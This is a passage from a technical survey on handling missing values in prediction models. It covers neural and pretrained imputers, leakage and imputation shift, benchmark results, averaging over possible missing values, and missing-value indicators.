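Neural imputers can learn more complicated relationships, and most of them produce random draws of the missing values instead of a single best guess. In adversarial imputers such as GAIN, one network fills the blanks while a second classifies values as filled or real, and the first learns to produce values that the second misclassifies. Variational imputers such as MIWAE summarize each row in a short random code and learn to rebuild the row from it. Masked autoencoders such as ReMasker also hide some of the known values and learn to restore them. Diffusion models learn to remove noise in small steps, which lets them turn pure noise into plausible values that fit the observed ones.

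Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Emputation* that these networks are often trained without an explicit assumption about why values are missing. Their method builds one in by choosing which known values to hide and in which rows. For example, a developer might assume that patients with a missing X2 resemble complete patients who have the same x1. Training then hides X2 only in complete rows. If the developer instead assumes MCAR, any row that has the relevant inputs can contribute. The data can't confirm either assumption, but the developer knows which one the imputer relies on.

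Random draws score worse than conditional means on root mean squared error (RMSE), the usual measure of accuracy. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) describes a simulation with two normal inputs in which half the values of one are missing. Regression had an RMSE of 0.60 and random draws 0.84. The running example gives almost the same figures. Given x1, X2 has a variance of 0.36, so the conditional mean has an RMSE of 0.6. A draw adds a random deviation with the same variance, which doubles the mean squared error to 0.72 and raises the RMSE to 0.85. But draws preserve X2's variance of 1, while conditional means reduce it to 0.64.

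For this reason, *Predicting missing values* (2026) recommends adding noise when the filled table is meant for statistical analysis. When the goal is to predict one patient's outcome, a single random draw usually makes the prediction less accurate. For example, if Y = X1 + X2 and the model adds the two inputs, as it would with complete data, a single draw also doubles the squared error of the prediction. Averaging the predictions from many draws, which the next section covers, removes this extra error.

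### A pretrained network that needs no fitting

Developers normally have to fit an imputer to each new table. Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, built TabImpute, which skips this step. It is a transformer, a network that can relate each part of its input to every other part. They trained it once, on about 1.2 million synthetic tables. They made each table by multiplying two small random matrices, so that its columns were related, and then deleted entries completely at random.

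TabImpute treats each cell in a new table as a separate prediction problem. It describes a cell by its row number, its column number, and all the values in its row and column. The network uses the observed cells as solved examples and fills in all the missing ones in one pass, without changing its weights. A table with 1,000 rows and 20 columns becomes 20,000 descriptions of 1,022 numbers each, so the method suits small and medium tables.

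Feitelberg and colleagues compared it with 14 other imputers on 42 small numerical datasets, using 11 ways of deleting values. The table shows some of the results for values missing completely at random. The errors are in units of each column's standard deviation, so filling in the mean would give an error of about 1.

| Imputer | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TabImpute | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| HyperImpute (chained, picks a model for each column) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
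| Chained random forests (MICE version) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| missForest | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| MIWAE (variational) | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| ReMasker (masked autoencoder) | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| GAIN (adversarial) | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| ForestDiffusion (diffusion with trees) | 1.27 | 0.22 |

TabImpute is clearly ahead by RMSE, with the four generative methods doing worse than the mean, but it is level with the older chained methods by R². The two measures probably disagree because some methods make very large errors on a few datasets, which would also explain the wide confidence intervals around their average RMSE. The small tables also put some rivals at a disadvantage. Feitelberg and colleagues note that ReMasker's developers mostly tested it on tables with at least 1,000 rows.

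A developer who knows why values go missing can train a specialized version in 10 to 15 hours on one high-end GPU. The version trained for values that go missing because of how large or small they are cut the RMSE on that pattern from 2.18 to 1.72, but raised it from 0.82 to 1.14 when values were missing completely at random. So training for the wrong mechanism can increase the error considerably.

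The comparison by Feitelberg and colleagues is large for the field. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) judges existing benchmarks inadequate because they cover either a handful of methods or very few datasets. It also calls for tests of whether sophisticated imputation is useful in later tasks, compared with models that work directly on incomplete data. Feitelberg and colleagues measured only how well the imputers restored deleted values, so their results can't show which approach works better in later tasks.

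### One new case at a time

A deployed model often has to handle one patient at a time, and many imputation packages can't do this. The original missForest package, for instance, fills in the table it is given but can't fill in a new row afterward. Albu and colleagues solved this by saving the starting values and every forest from every round, so that a new case can pass through the same forests in the same order. Their package also fits a forest for each input that was never missing in training, in case it is missing later.

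Other imputers need the training data each time they fill in a new case. Nearest-neighbor imputation searches the training rows for the most similar ones and averages their values. TabImpute also needs a table around the new case, because it uses columns as well as rows. Keeping this data available may be a problem if it consists of patient records.

The imputer also has to work without the outcome, which is still unknown when the prediction is made. Statisticians normally include the outcome when they impute, because leaving it out biases their coefficient estimates. But if Y = X1 + X2, an imputer with access to Y can recover X2 exactly, as Y − x1. A developer who tested the model this way would measure an error of 0 on cases where the lowest possible error without Y is 0.36.

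Using the outcome to fill in missing inputs matters more when the outcome is closely tied to the inputs. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) predicted bloodstream infections in hospital patients with a catheter in a central vein. They tried three versions of chained imputation: without the outcome, with the outcome in training but blank in testing, and with the outcome in both, which is impossible in real use. The results were about the same. Gao and colleagues note that the inputs predicted infections only weakly, so the outcome could add little information about the inputs. They expect larger differences where outcomes are easier to predict.

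Finally, the test data must be filled by the same imputer that filled the training data. Suppose a lab value has a training mean of 0, and the predictor has learned that exactly 0 stands for "missing". If the developer then tests the model on a sicker ward, where the mean is 1, and fits a new imputer there, it fills the blanks with 1, and the predictor treats them as real, high results. Le Morvan and Varoquaux call this an imputation shift and criticize an earlier benchmark for it. They criticize two others for fitting one imputer to the training and test data together, which is a form of data leakage because the test cases influence how the imputer fills the blanks.

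Bertsimas and colleagues measured the size of these errors with MICE. Their reference procedure imputed the training set first, then used the completed training set to fill the test set. Imputing both sets together raised the measured accuracy by about 0.004 to 0.005 on fully simulated data and made no clear difference on real tables. Filling the test set using the original, incomplete training set lowered accuracy by 0.001 to 0.008 in the seven of eleven settings where the difference was statistically significant. These differences are small, but so is the benefit of a better imputer in many cases, so leakage can change which method appears best.

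### Imputers learn from the wrong rows

An imputer for X2 can learn only from rows where X2 was observed, but it must fill in rows where X2 is missing. Under MCAR, both groups of rows have the same distribution. Shannon and colleagues show that when missingness depends on the data, many standard imputers are fitted to the wrong population, even under MAR.

Suppose X1 is 0, 1 or 2 in equal numbers of patients, and X2 averages 0, 1 and 4 in these groups. X2 is missing for 10%, 50% and 90% of patients in the three groups. This is MAR, because missingness depends only on X1. A straight line predicting X2 from X1, fitted to the observed rows, mostly reflects the patients with low X1. It predicts 2.95 for the group with X1 = 2, which has a true average of 4 and most of the missing values. Over all the missing values, the mean squared difference between the line's predictions and the true group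 averages is 0.72.

The remedy is to weight each observed row by how common rows like it are among the missing ones, compared with the observed ones:

w(x_obs) = p(x_obs | missing) / p(x_obs | observed).

Up to a constant factor, this equals the probability that the value is missing divided by the probability that it is observed. Shannon and colleagues estimate those probabilities with a logistic regression. In the example, the weights are 1/9, 1 and 9. The weighted line predicts 3.88 for the last group, and the mean squared distance falls to 0.14.

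A more flexible imputer wouldn't need the weights. If it learned a separate average for each group, it would fill in 0, 1 and 4 with or without them, because under MAR the relationship between X1 and X2 is the same in observed and missing rows. Shannon and colleagues prove more generally that the bias disappears if the imputer can represent the true conditional mean. In their simulations on eight datasets, weighting reduced the RMSE by 3% on average, with smaller gains for random forests and neural networks than for linear models. Under MNAR, the relationship may differ between observed and missing rows, and weights based on observed values can't correct that.

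### Nineteen datasets and a million runs

Le Morvan and Varoquaux tested how much a better imputer improves the final prediction, using 19 public datasets with numerical outcomes, such as house prices and bicycle rentals. The datasets had 3 to 79 inputs and about 3,300 to 50,000 training rows. The researchers deleted either 20% or 50% of the input values completely at random. They chose random deletion because it is the easiest case for imputers, so the gains should be close to the largest a developer can hope for.

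The study compared four imputers: the column mean, chained linear regressions, chained random forests, and the formula for normally distributed data with estimated covariances. The predictors were a plain neural network, SAINT (a transformer for tables), and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees). Every combination was run with and without missing indicators. SAINT and XGBoost can also take missing values directly, which brought the total to 26 pipelines. Each imputer was fitted on the training rows only.

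Each pipeline ran on 10 random splits of each dataset, and the plain network and XGBoost went through 50 rounds of tuning. Le Morvan and Varoquaux also repeated the experiment with simulated outcomes that were linear in the inputs. They report around a million runs in total, which took 325 days of processor time.

R², the share of the variance that a method explains, measures the accuracy of both imputation and prediction here. The best and worst imputers differed in R² by about 0.5 on average when 20% of values were missing and by 0.3 when 50% were missing. Chained forests were the most accurate at 20%. At 50% the normal formula was the most accurate, and it ran about a hundred times faster than the forests.

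For each dataset and predictor, Le Morvan and Varoquaux used four imputers and ten splits, which gave 40 pairs of imputation R² and prediction R². They fitted a line through these pairs, and its slope is the gain in prediction R² per unit of imputation R². Most slopes were positive, so better imputation tended to go with better prediction. But the slopes rarely exceeded 0.1, so raising imputation R² by 0.1 typically raised prediction R² by 0.01 or less.

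For XGBoost, the average slope was about 0.025 or lower. With 50% of values missing, switching from mean imputation to the best imputer raised imputation accuracy by 0.3, which would improve XGBoost's predictions by about 0.0075. A model that explained 80% of the variance would then explain 80.75%. A newly published imputer usually improves on its predecessors by far less than 0.3.

The plain network had the steepest slopes, including 0.23 on the bicycle data. Without missingness indicators, the effect was statistically significant for the plain network but not for SAINT or XGBoost, and adding the indicators reduced it further. No combination was best on every dataset, and XGBoost with chained forests and indicators, one of the strongest, beat all the others on only 4 of the 19.

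### Why the gains shrink

A filled value is calculated from the observed ones, so it can't recover information that only the missing value contained. For example, filling X2 with 0.8 · x1 adds nothing that the predictor couldn't compute from x1. A good imputer can still reduce how much the predictor has to learn.

The running example shows that the benefit of better imputation depends on the predictor. Half of the X2 values are missing by chance, Y = X1 + X2, and the variance of Y is 3.6. Imputing the conditional mean instead of the mean raises imputation R² from 0 to 0.64.

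| Predictor | Prediction R², mean filled in | Prediction R², conditional mean filled in | Gain per unit of imputation R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete data, never retrained | 0.861 | 0.950 | 0.14 |
| Linear model trained on the filled data | 0.926 | 0.950 | 0.04 |
| Ideal flexible model trained on the filled data | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |

The first model cannot adjust to the imputed values, so it depends entirely on the imputer. Retraining a linear model recovers most of the loss from crude imputation, and retraining an ideal flexible model recovers all of it. Of the three predictors in the benchmark, XGBoost is closest to this ideal, which is consistent with its nearly flat slopes.

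Other causes are specific to real data. An imputer may accurately restore an input that has no bearing on the outcome. Prediction models also seem to rely less on imputed values than on observed ones. Le Morvan and Varoquaux shuffled the two most important inputs in each dataset and measured how much this worsened XGBoost's predictions. On average, an input mattered about half as much when it was imputed as when it was observed.

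Curved outcomes add a further difficulty because the jumps described in the previous section remain even when the imputer is accurate. In the benchmark, this seems to have made the gains from better imputation less dependable, but not much smaller. The slopes for real and simulated linear outcomes were similar, but the correlation between imputation accuracy and prediction accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 lower on average for real outcomes, and close to zero for many datasets.

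That pattern may not hold for small datasets. In simulations with 40 to 1,000 training rows and values missing completely at random, Bertsimas and colleagues found that MICE raised R² over mean filling by 0.004 when the outcome was linear and by 0.032 when a neural network generated it. With so few rows, a predictor has less data from which to learn to compensate for crude filled-in values.

### When high values go missing

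Le Morvan and Varoquaux repeated their experiments with an MNAR mechanism in which larger values were more likely to be missing. With half the values missing, a value one standard deviation above the mean had a 69% chance of being deleted, compared with 31% for a value one standard deviation below it. The slopes were lower than under MCAR. For XGBoost and SAINT without missing indicators, better imputation went with worse predictions on average.

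A missing entry now suggested a high value. A more accurate imputer fills it with a plausible number, which makes it harder to tell that the value was missing. That number will also tend to be too low, because the imputer learned mostly from smaller values. Bertsimas and colleagues got a similar result by deleting all values above a cutoff. MICE then lowered R² by 0.10 to 0.13 compared with mean filling, much more than it ever raised it under MCAR.

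### Evidence from health data

In hospital records, values often go missing for a reason, and the inputs are often related to each other. Gao and colleagues studied 30,862 periods of catheter use at a Belgian hospital, 970 of which led to a bloodstream infection. They updated each patient's predicted risk daily, using 21 inputs. Without missing indicators, the simplest method, filling in the median or the most common category, did best. It reached an AUROC of 0.776 on its best day, compared with 0.768 for single regression imputation. Multiple imputation, random forests and models of each patient's earlier measurements didn't beat it either. Filling in constants and adding missing indicators reached 0.782.

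The infection predictions didn't improve even though the random forests restored the missing values fairly well. For most inputs, the forests' squared error was less than half that of mean filling. The data come from a single hospital in 2012 and 2013, and infections were hard to predict with any method, which leaves little room for differences between methods.

Earlier studies reviewed by Le Morvan and Varoquaux had similar results. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) tested imputers with boosted trees on large health databases and found no method significantly better than filling in the mean and adding missing indicators. Shadbahr and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of imputer had a real but small effect on classification. They also found that imputers that distort the distribution of the data may harm the interpretation of a model more than its accuracy.

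When inputs are only weakly correlated, an imputer has little information from which to predict a missing value. Albu and colleagues simulated four related inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.1, which they consider low but realistic. At that correlation, three inputs together explain only 2.5% of the variance of the fourth, and no imputer noticeably beat filling in the mean. Several of the more elaborate methods were less accurate than the mean at restoring the values because they had fitted noise.

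### Where better imputation pays

The clearest gains come with linear predictors. Shannon and colleagues tested this on a letter-recognition dataset with values missing at random (MAR). XGBoost was about equally accurate with every imputer and with no imputation at all, but logistic regression, a linear classifier, benefited substantially. Every learned imputer beat mean filling with missing indicators, and using weights to correct the imputer's bias helped further.

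On a second dataset, with a numerical outcome, the weighted imputers typically beat the versions without learned imputation for both XGBoost and the linear model. So a flexible predictor can still benefit from a good imputer, but it is hard to know whether it will on a given dataset without trying it with and without learned imputation.

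## Averaging over the values an input might have had

Even an accurate imputer can lead to a wrong prediction when the outcome is a curved function. In the running example with Y = X2², x1 = 2 and X2 missing, the conditional mean gave 2.56 instead of 2.92. Marginalization avoids this error by considering every value that X2 could have had. The model makes a prediction for each value and averages the predictions, giving likelier values more weight:

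P(Y | x_obs) = ∫ P(Y | x_obs, x_mis) · p(x_mis | x_obs) dx_mis.

Here P(Y | x_obs, x_mis) is an ordinary model for complete cases, and p(x_mis | x_obs) is the distribution of the missing inputs given the observed ones, which the developer must know or learn. The mask doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the prediction is missingness-unconditional.

### How many draws it takes

Given x1 = 2, X2 is normal with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. We can roughly approximate the integral with two equally likely values, 1.0 and 2.2, which are one standard deviation below and above the mean. Their squares, 1.00 and 4.84, average 2.92, which is also the value of the full integral.

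Most models don't allow such a shortcut, so the usual method is to draw random values of the missing input and average the predictions. Among cases with x1 = 2, X2² has a standard deviation of about 2, so the average over K draws typically misses 2.92 by about 2/√K, which is 0.63 with 10 draws, 0.2 with 100 and 0.02 with 10,000. Filling in the conditional mean misses by 0.36, so averaging needs at least 31 draws to have a lower expected squared error.

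### Multiple imputation at prediction time

Statisticians normally use multiple imputation to estimate coefficients. Josse and colleagues analyze its use for prediction when the developer already has a single predictor for complete data. If a new case has missing values, the developer fills them in many times with random draws, runs the predictor on each completed version and averages the results.

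Averaging predictions over the values the missing inputs might have had provably gives the Bayes predictor if two conditions hold. First, the outcome must equal a function of the complete inputs plus noise that averages zero given the observed inputs. Second, once the observed inputs are known, the mask must carry no further information about the outcome. Inputs that are missing at random (MAR) meet the second condition as long as missingness has no separate link to the outcome. The coin-flip example from the first section violates it because the outcome depends on the mask itself, so more draws don't help.

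The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the true complete-data function and the true distribution of the missing inputs. With MCAR gaps and plenty of data, the complete rows are enough to learn the function. Drawing the missing inputs is easy if they are jointly normal, but more complicated models may need a slower method that generates a long chain of draws.

The main advantage is that the predictor needs no training examples with missing values. The hospital in the first section could use its research-cohort model in the emergency department without retraining it. Each incomplete case then requires K runs of the predictor.

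### Averaging inside the first layer

Śmieja, Struski and colleagues (2018), in *Processing of missing data by neural networks*, avoid random draws by averaging earlier in the computation. If an input is missing, the weighted sum in a first-layer ReLU unit is uncertain, so they replace the unit's output with its expected value. For a sum that is normal with mean m and standard deviation s,

E[ReLU] = m · Φ(m/s) + s · φ(m/s),

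where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ is its density. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(x2 − 1.6) for a case with x1 = 2 and X2 missing. Its sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. Filling in the conditional mean gives an output of 0, while the expected output is 0.6 × 0.399 = 0.24. The rest of the network is unchanged and runs once.

The distribution of the inputs is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. The unit's expected output is the weighted average of the formula over these components. Śmieja and colleagues treat the inputs as independent within each component to limit the number of parameters. The observed values can then change the distribution predicted for the missing ones only by making some components more likely than others. With a single component, x1 would carry no information about X2, and the prediction for X2² would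 be 1 instead of 2.92. More components help, but using k components makes the first layer about 2k times slower.

In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, expected activations give exactly the average of the network's predictions. In a deeper network, the later layers apply curved functions to averages, which brings back the original error. Śmieja and colleagues prove that the expected outputs of all possible ReLU units together determine the distribution of the missing inputs. Later layers could therefore correct the error in principle, but a real first layer has only a limited number of units.

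If the gaps are MAR, a standard algorithm can fit the mixture to incomplete data. In their experiments, Śmieja and colleagues instead adjusted the mixture together with the network's weights to improve the predictions. This doesn't require MAR, but it requires gaps in the training data, and the mixture may not resemble the real inputs. In a toy example with four clusters of points, the mixture's two components came to represent the two classes.

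Their largest classification test used 11,500 one-second recordings of brain activity, each belonging to one of five classes. Each recording had 178 readings, and they deleted some of these at random. The table shows accuracy, which was 0.836 with nothing deleted.

| Readings deleted | Mean filled in | MICE | One draw from a Gaussian mixture | Missing inputs dropped, others scaled up | Expected activation |
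|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.799 | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| 50% | 0.703 | 0.816 | 0.801 | 0.780 | 0.817 |
| 75% | 0.624 | 0.786 | 0.748 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| 90% | 0.596 | 0.670 | 0.697 | 0.749 | 0.760 |

The single draw is the closest comparison because it also uses a Gaussian mixture. Expected activation did slightly worse than the single draw at 25% but beat it by 0.063 at 90%. MICE did about as well as expected activation until 75%, and at 90% the simple rescaling method came within 0.011 of expected activation.

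Expected activation beat the best of four imputation methods on five of seven small datasets with naturally missing values, tied on one and lost on one. The largest gain was 0.044. The gain on the hepatitis data was 0.021, or about three of the 155 patients.

### A generative model joined to the predictor

A mixture with independent inputs describes images and other complex data poorly. Ipsen, Mattei and Frellsen (2022), in *How to deal with missing data in supervised deep learning?*, use a variational network instead. They assume MAR, and a prediction takes four steps:

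1. An encoder network turns the observed values into a distribution over short codes, from which the method draws K codes.
2. A decoder network turns each code into a distribution over the missing values, from which the method draws one set.
3. The predictor, which can be any ordinary network, runs on each of the K completed cases.
4. The method takes a weighted average of the K predictions.

The weight of a code z is proportional to p(x_obs | z) · p(z) / q(z | x_obs). The numerator is large if the code is common and fits the observed values well. The denominator is the probability that the encoder proposes the code, so dividing by it reduces the weight of codes proposed too often. *MIWAE* (2018), which introduced the generative part, notes that such weighted averages become exact only as the number of draws goes to infinity.

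Ipsen and colleagues used 5 draws per case when training on small images and 25 on tables, and they suggest about 10,000 for testing. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of draws. They trained the generative part first and then froze it, so comparing the method with a single fill from the same kind of generative model nearly isolates the effect of averaging.

One experiment shows how replacing a missing input with a single value can complicate the predictor's task. The points lie in three layers, with one class in the two outer layers and the other in the middle. When the coordinate that separates the layers is missing, the probability of the outer class is 2/3. Filling in the conditional mean of that coordinate puts the point in the middle layer. A classifier trained on filled data therefore has to predict 2/3 for the outer class along a narrow strip where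 complete cases belong to the other class. This takes four sigmoid units (smooth steps from 0 to 1), while the complete-data boundary takes two. Averaging predictions over the possible values of the missing coordinate leaves the complete-data boundary unchanged.

A network with three hidden layers of 50 units could learn the strip anyway. Its accuracy was 81% with averaging, 80% with zero filling and 78% with a single fill from the generative model. On three other shapes, these methods performed almost identically. Averaging helped more when the network had few hidden units. This is expected from Le Morvan and colleagues' theorem, because it relies on a flexible predictor. Ipsen and colleagues also tested expected activation on three of the four shapes. It was 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than averaging, and its results varied more.

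Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, apply the same small filters everywhere, which makes it harder for them to learn exceptions for filled regions. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, averaging was significantly more accurate than any single imputation. Results were more mixed on photographs of house numbers, where the networks were trained on images with only a 20 × 20 square of the 32 × 32 pixels visible.

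| Method | 4 layers, incomplete test images | 8 layers, incomplete test images | 8 layers, complete test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Single fill from the generative model | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.921 |
| Zero | 0.816 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Constant learned in training | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.895 |

Averaging beat the single fill by only 0.003 to 0.006. With eight layers, zero filling matched averaging on incomplete images but was 0.021 worse on complete ones. The network trained with averaging had apparently learned a function closer to the true complete-data function, which is useful if later cases will have fewer gaps. On small regression tables, no method was clearly best, and accurate single imputations did as well as averaging.

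### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Averaging over the wrong values gives the wrong average. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness*, bound the resulting error:

error ≤ L · ε_post + ε_pred.

L is the steepest rate at which the complete-data prediction changes with the missing input. ε_post is the distance between the assumed and true distributions of that input, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. ε_pred is the predictor's own error. If Y = 3 · X2 and the assumed distribution of X2 is the true one shifted down by 0.5, the first term, L · ε_post, is 3 · 0.5 = 1.5, however many draws the method uses.

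When values are MNAR, the distribution a model learns from the recorded values can differ greatly from that of the missing ones. In the running example, suppose X2 goes missing whenever it is above its average for the given x1. Among cases with x1 = 2, every recorded X2 is then below 1.6. A generative model that assumes MAR learns only this lower half, and averaging X2² over it gives 1.39. The missing values are all above 1.6, and their squares average 4.45. The simpler method of zero-filling is far more accurate here, because a flexible network could learn to predict 4.45 from the outcomes of training rows where X2 is missing.

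One remedy is to model the missingness as well. *not-MIWAE* (Ipsen, Mattei and Frellsen, 2020) adds a network that estimates the probability of each mask given the complete data, including the missing values. The developer still has to assume a form for the missingness mechanism, but can build in prior knowledge, for example that an input tends to go missing when its value is high. The 2022 paper mentions this approach as a way to extend its predictor beyond MAR.

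### Learning the averaged prediction directly

A network can also learn to predict the average directly, without sampling the missing values. Singh and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing a treatment whose harm depends on an undiagnosed disease and an unknown patient preference. The doctor could sample both many times and average the harm. But if the training data record the harm, a network can learn to predict the expected harm from the known information, so a single run replaces the sampling. This works only if the network was trained to predict that quantity and does so as accurately as sampling would.

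Liang and colleagues apply this to structural missingness, where some values are undefined or one gap causes another. For example, someone who skips the question "Do you smoke?" also has no answer for cigarettes per day. They generate artificial tables from random causal models, in which gaps can depend on the values and on other gaps. A transformer receives the incomplete table with some of the labels and is trained to predict the rest. Because the hidden values helped produce those labels, the network can minimize its error only by learning to average over them, both in the new case and in the table's other rows.

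Training took 120 hours on one GPU. The network then handles a new table in a single pass, with no further fitting. Unlike the earlier methods in this section, it receives the mask, so its predictions are conditional on which values are missing. Its guarantees cover MNAR gaps only if the real mechanism resembles the artificial ones closely enough. Liang and colleagues state that they haven't made MNAR solvable without assumptions.

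They compared 50 methods on 43 public classification datasets with real missing values. The table shows the average AUROC. TabPFN is an established network that is also pretrained on artificial tables.

| Method | Up to 10% missing (33 datasets) | Over 10% missing (10 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' network | 0.869 | 0.817 |
| Same network, trained without gaps that cause other gaps | 0.866 | 0.807 |
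| Boosted trees with the best imputer | 0.866 | 0.811 |
| Boosted trees without an imputer | 0.864 | 0.805 |
| TabPFN with the best imputer | 0.857 | 0.802 |
| TabPFN without an imputer | 0.855 | 0.799 |

The network beat TabPFN paired with its best imputer by 0.012 and 0.016, but averaging may not fully explain the difference, because the two models were also trained on different artificial tables. The network beat the best boosted trees by only 0.003 and 0.006. Its average rank was 17th out of 50 on the datasets with few gaps and 11th on the others, so several methods usually beat it on a given dataset.

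It is much faster than the strongest competitors once trained. A table with 1,000 rows and 50 inputs took 0.06 seconds, compared with more than two minutes for the best combinations of boosted trees and imputers. XGBoost without an imputer took less than 5 seconds, and its average AUROC was only 0.006 lower on the datasets with few missing values and 0.013 lower on the rest.

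## Telling the network which inputs are missing

After imputation, a network often can't distinguish a filled value from a real one. The simplest remedy is to give it the mask as well. With d inputs, it then receives the d values after imputation and d missing indicators. If x1 = 2 and x2 is missing and filled with zero, the network receives (2, 0, 0, 1). If x1 = 2 and x2 is observed to be 0, it receives (2, 0, 0, 0). The indicators can add information about the outcome and can also make the best prediction easier to learn.

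### Gaps that carry information

Which data are missing from a record can be strongly linked to the outcome. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) groups patients by which of four data sources their records contained and reports each group's hospital readmission rate. Except in one group of five patients, the rates ranged from 8.7% to 20.7%, with the highest rate among patients who had all four sources.

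Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2022) worked out in *The Missing Indicator Method* how a linear model uses indicators when missing values are replaced with the mean. If the model has a single input, adding the indicator doesn't change that input's weight. It lets the model predict, whenever the input is missing, the average outcome of such cases. In the first section's coin-flip example, that gives the correct prediction of 1.5.

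With several inputs, suppose that they are independent and that each one's chance of going missing depends only on its own value. The weight on the indicator for input j is then

γ_j = E[Y | X_j missing] − E[Y | X_j observed].

If patients without a blood test stay in hospital for 9 days on average and the others stay for 6, the indicator adds 3 days to the prediction. When values are missing completely at random and the mask has no link to the outcome, the indicator's best weight is zero. With unlimited data, useless indicators therefore don't make a linear model's predictions worse.

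Giving the network the mask may not improve its predictions, even if the mask is related to the outcome. If the observed inputs fully explain that relationship, as they can under MAR, the best possible prediction is the same with or without the mask.

### The indicator as a switch

A network still has to learn that best prediction, and an indicator can help it do so even when the indicator carries no information. In an earlier example, the outcome was X², X was missing by chance, and the network needed a steep spike at zero to predict 1 for the filled cases. With an indicator M, the network can compute x² + M, which is correct for both observed and filled cases and has no spike.

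Sometimes the indicator has to change the weight on another input. In the running example with Y = X1 + X2, the best prediction is x1 + x2 for complete cases and 1.8 · x1 when X2 is missing. A linear model can't make this change, because its indicator only adds a constant. Its error stays at 0.26, while the optimum is 0.18. A neural network can make the change with two ReLU units:

0.8 · ReLU(x1 − 10 · (1 − M2)) − 0.8 · ReLU(−x1 − 10 · (1 − M2)).

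When X2 is missing, M2 is 1 and the expression equals 0.8 · x1, which is the correction the network needs. When X2 is observed, M2 is 0, so both units output zero for any x1 between −10 and 10.

The benchmark by Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggests that real networks benefit in this way. They deleted values completely at random, so the mask held no information about the outcome, yet adding indicators generally improved the predictions. On the bicycle data, the plain network gained from better imputation (a slope of 0.23), but that gain disappeared when indicators were added (a slope of −0.01).

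As a control, they shuffled the indicators separately within each case, which kept the number of ones but no longer showed which inputs were missing. Shuffling made predictions worse for the plain network and SAINT, and left XGBoost's performance unchanged. The benefit of the true mask therefore doesn't come from the number of gaps, or from extra inputs guarding against overfitting. This result fits Le Morvan and Varoquaux's suggestion that the indicators work as switches at the jumps, although the control doesn't test the switching itself.

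XGBoost's results show that a realistic imputed value can hide the fact that an input was missing. With half of the values missing and no indicators to mark which ones, none of the four imputers improved on XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values. When XGBoost had the indicators, it benefited from better imputation, especially from chained forests.

In data with real missing values, Paterakis and colleagues (2024), whose study Le Morvan and Varoquaux review, similarly found that adding indicators gave small but significant gains with most imputers. For automated model building, they recommend filling in the mean or the most common category and adding indicators by default.

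### Too many indicators

Every indicator adds weights that the model must learn from limited data. In ordinary linear regression, each useless weight raises the expected squared error by roughly the noise variance divided by the number of training rows. With 10,000 rows, 1,000 useless indicators would raise the expected error by about a tenth of the noise variance.

Van Ness and colleagues propose keeping only the indicators that have a detectable link to the outcome. Their selective method works as follows:

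1. For each input, test whether its indicator is related to the outcome. The test compares average outcomes if the outcome is a number, and frequencies if it is a category.
2. Adjust the results for the number of tests, so that on average no more than about 10% of the indicators kept are false discoveries.
3. Add only the indicators that pass.

The 10% limit is deliberately loose, because dropping an informative indicator usually costs more than keeping a useless one.

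Van Ness and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with 1,000 inputs in correlated blocks. In some blocks, low values were more likely to go missing, which made the gaps informative. In the others, values went missing at random. When few blocks had informative gaps, a linear model did better with the selected indicators than with all of them. It did almost as well with the selected indicators as with exactly the informative ones. Neural networks had similar errors with all three sets of indicators.

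They also deleted values from 12 real datasets, making the gaps informative in about half of the inputs. Indicators improved linear models and neural networks on almost all of these datasets, and the selective version usually did better on those with many inputs. Filling in the mean and adding indicators often predicted about as well as learned imputers with indicators, and was orders of magnitude faster.

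The final experiment used intensive-care records with naturally missing values in 17 clinical variables. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, whether they would leave within seven days, and which of 25 conditions they had. Adding indicators improved logistic regression and neural networks on all three tasks and never made predictions worse.

The selective method can drop indicators that would help a neural network. Under MCAR, the mask normally has no link to the outcome, so the tests reject most of the indicators, even though these indicators helped in Le Morvan and Varoquaux's benchmark. The tests only check whether an indicator carries information about the outcome, so they can't detect its usefulness as a switch.

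### Compressing the mask

In *Deep learning with missing data*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) show that neural networks can also overfit the mask. In their example, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, each is missing with probability 0.3, and zeros replace the missing values. The outcome is 3 · X1² plus a little noise. The best prediction is 3 · x1² when X1 is observed and 1 when it is missing, so only the mask indicator for X1 is useful. With 1,000 training cases and up to 50 inputs, a network given the whole mask could do worse than one given no mask.

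One reason is that masks rarely repeat. With 50 inputs, the chance that any two of the 1,000 cases share a mask is less than one in a million. A network can then use the mask to identify individual training cases and fit their noise.

The distance between two masks can also be a poor guide to whether they need similar prediction functions. Masks that agree only on the first entry are almost as far apart as possible but can share the same best function, while masks that differ only in that entry are close together but can need different ones. A network that treats nearby masks alike then starts from a wrong assumption about which cases are similar.

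Van Ness and colleagues saw no such harm when they gave neural networks 1,000 indicators. But their outcome was linear in the inputs and they had ten times as many training cases, so it remains unclear at what point the raw mask starts to do harm.

Ma and colleagues' solution, the Pattern Embedded Neural Network (PENN), consists of three smaller networks:

prediction = f3(f1(z), f2(m)).

The first network, f1, processes the filled values z, which can come from any imputer. The second, f2, reduces the mask m to a few numbers, three in this example. The third, f3, combines the two outputs. All three train together to predict the outcome, so f2 can learn to give similar numbers to masks that need similar predictions.

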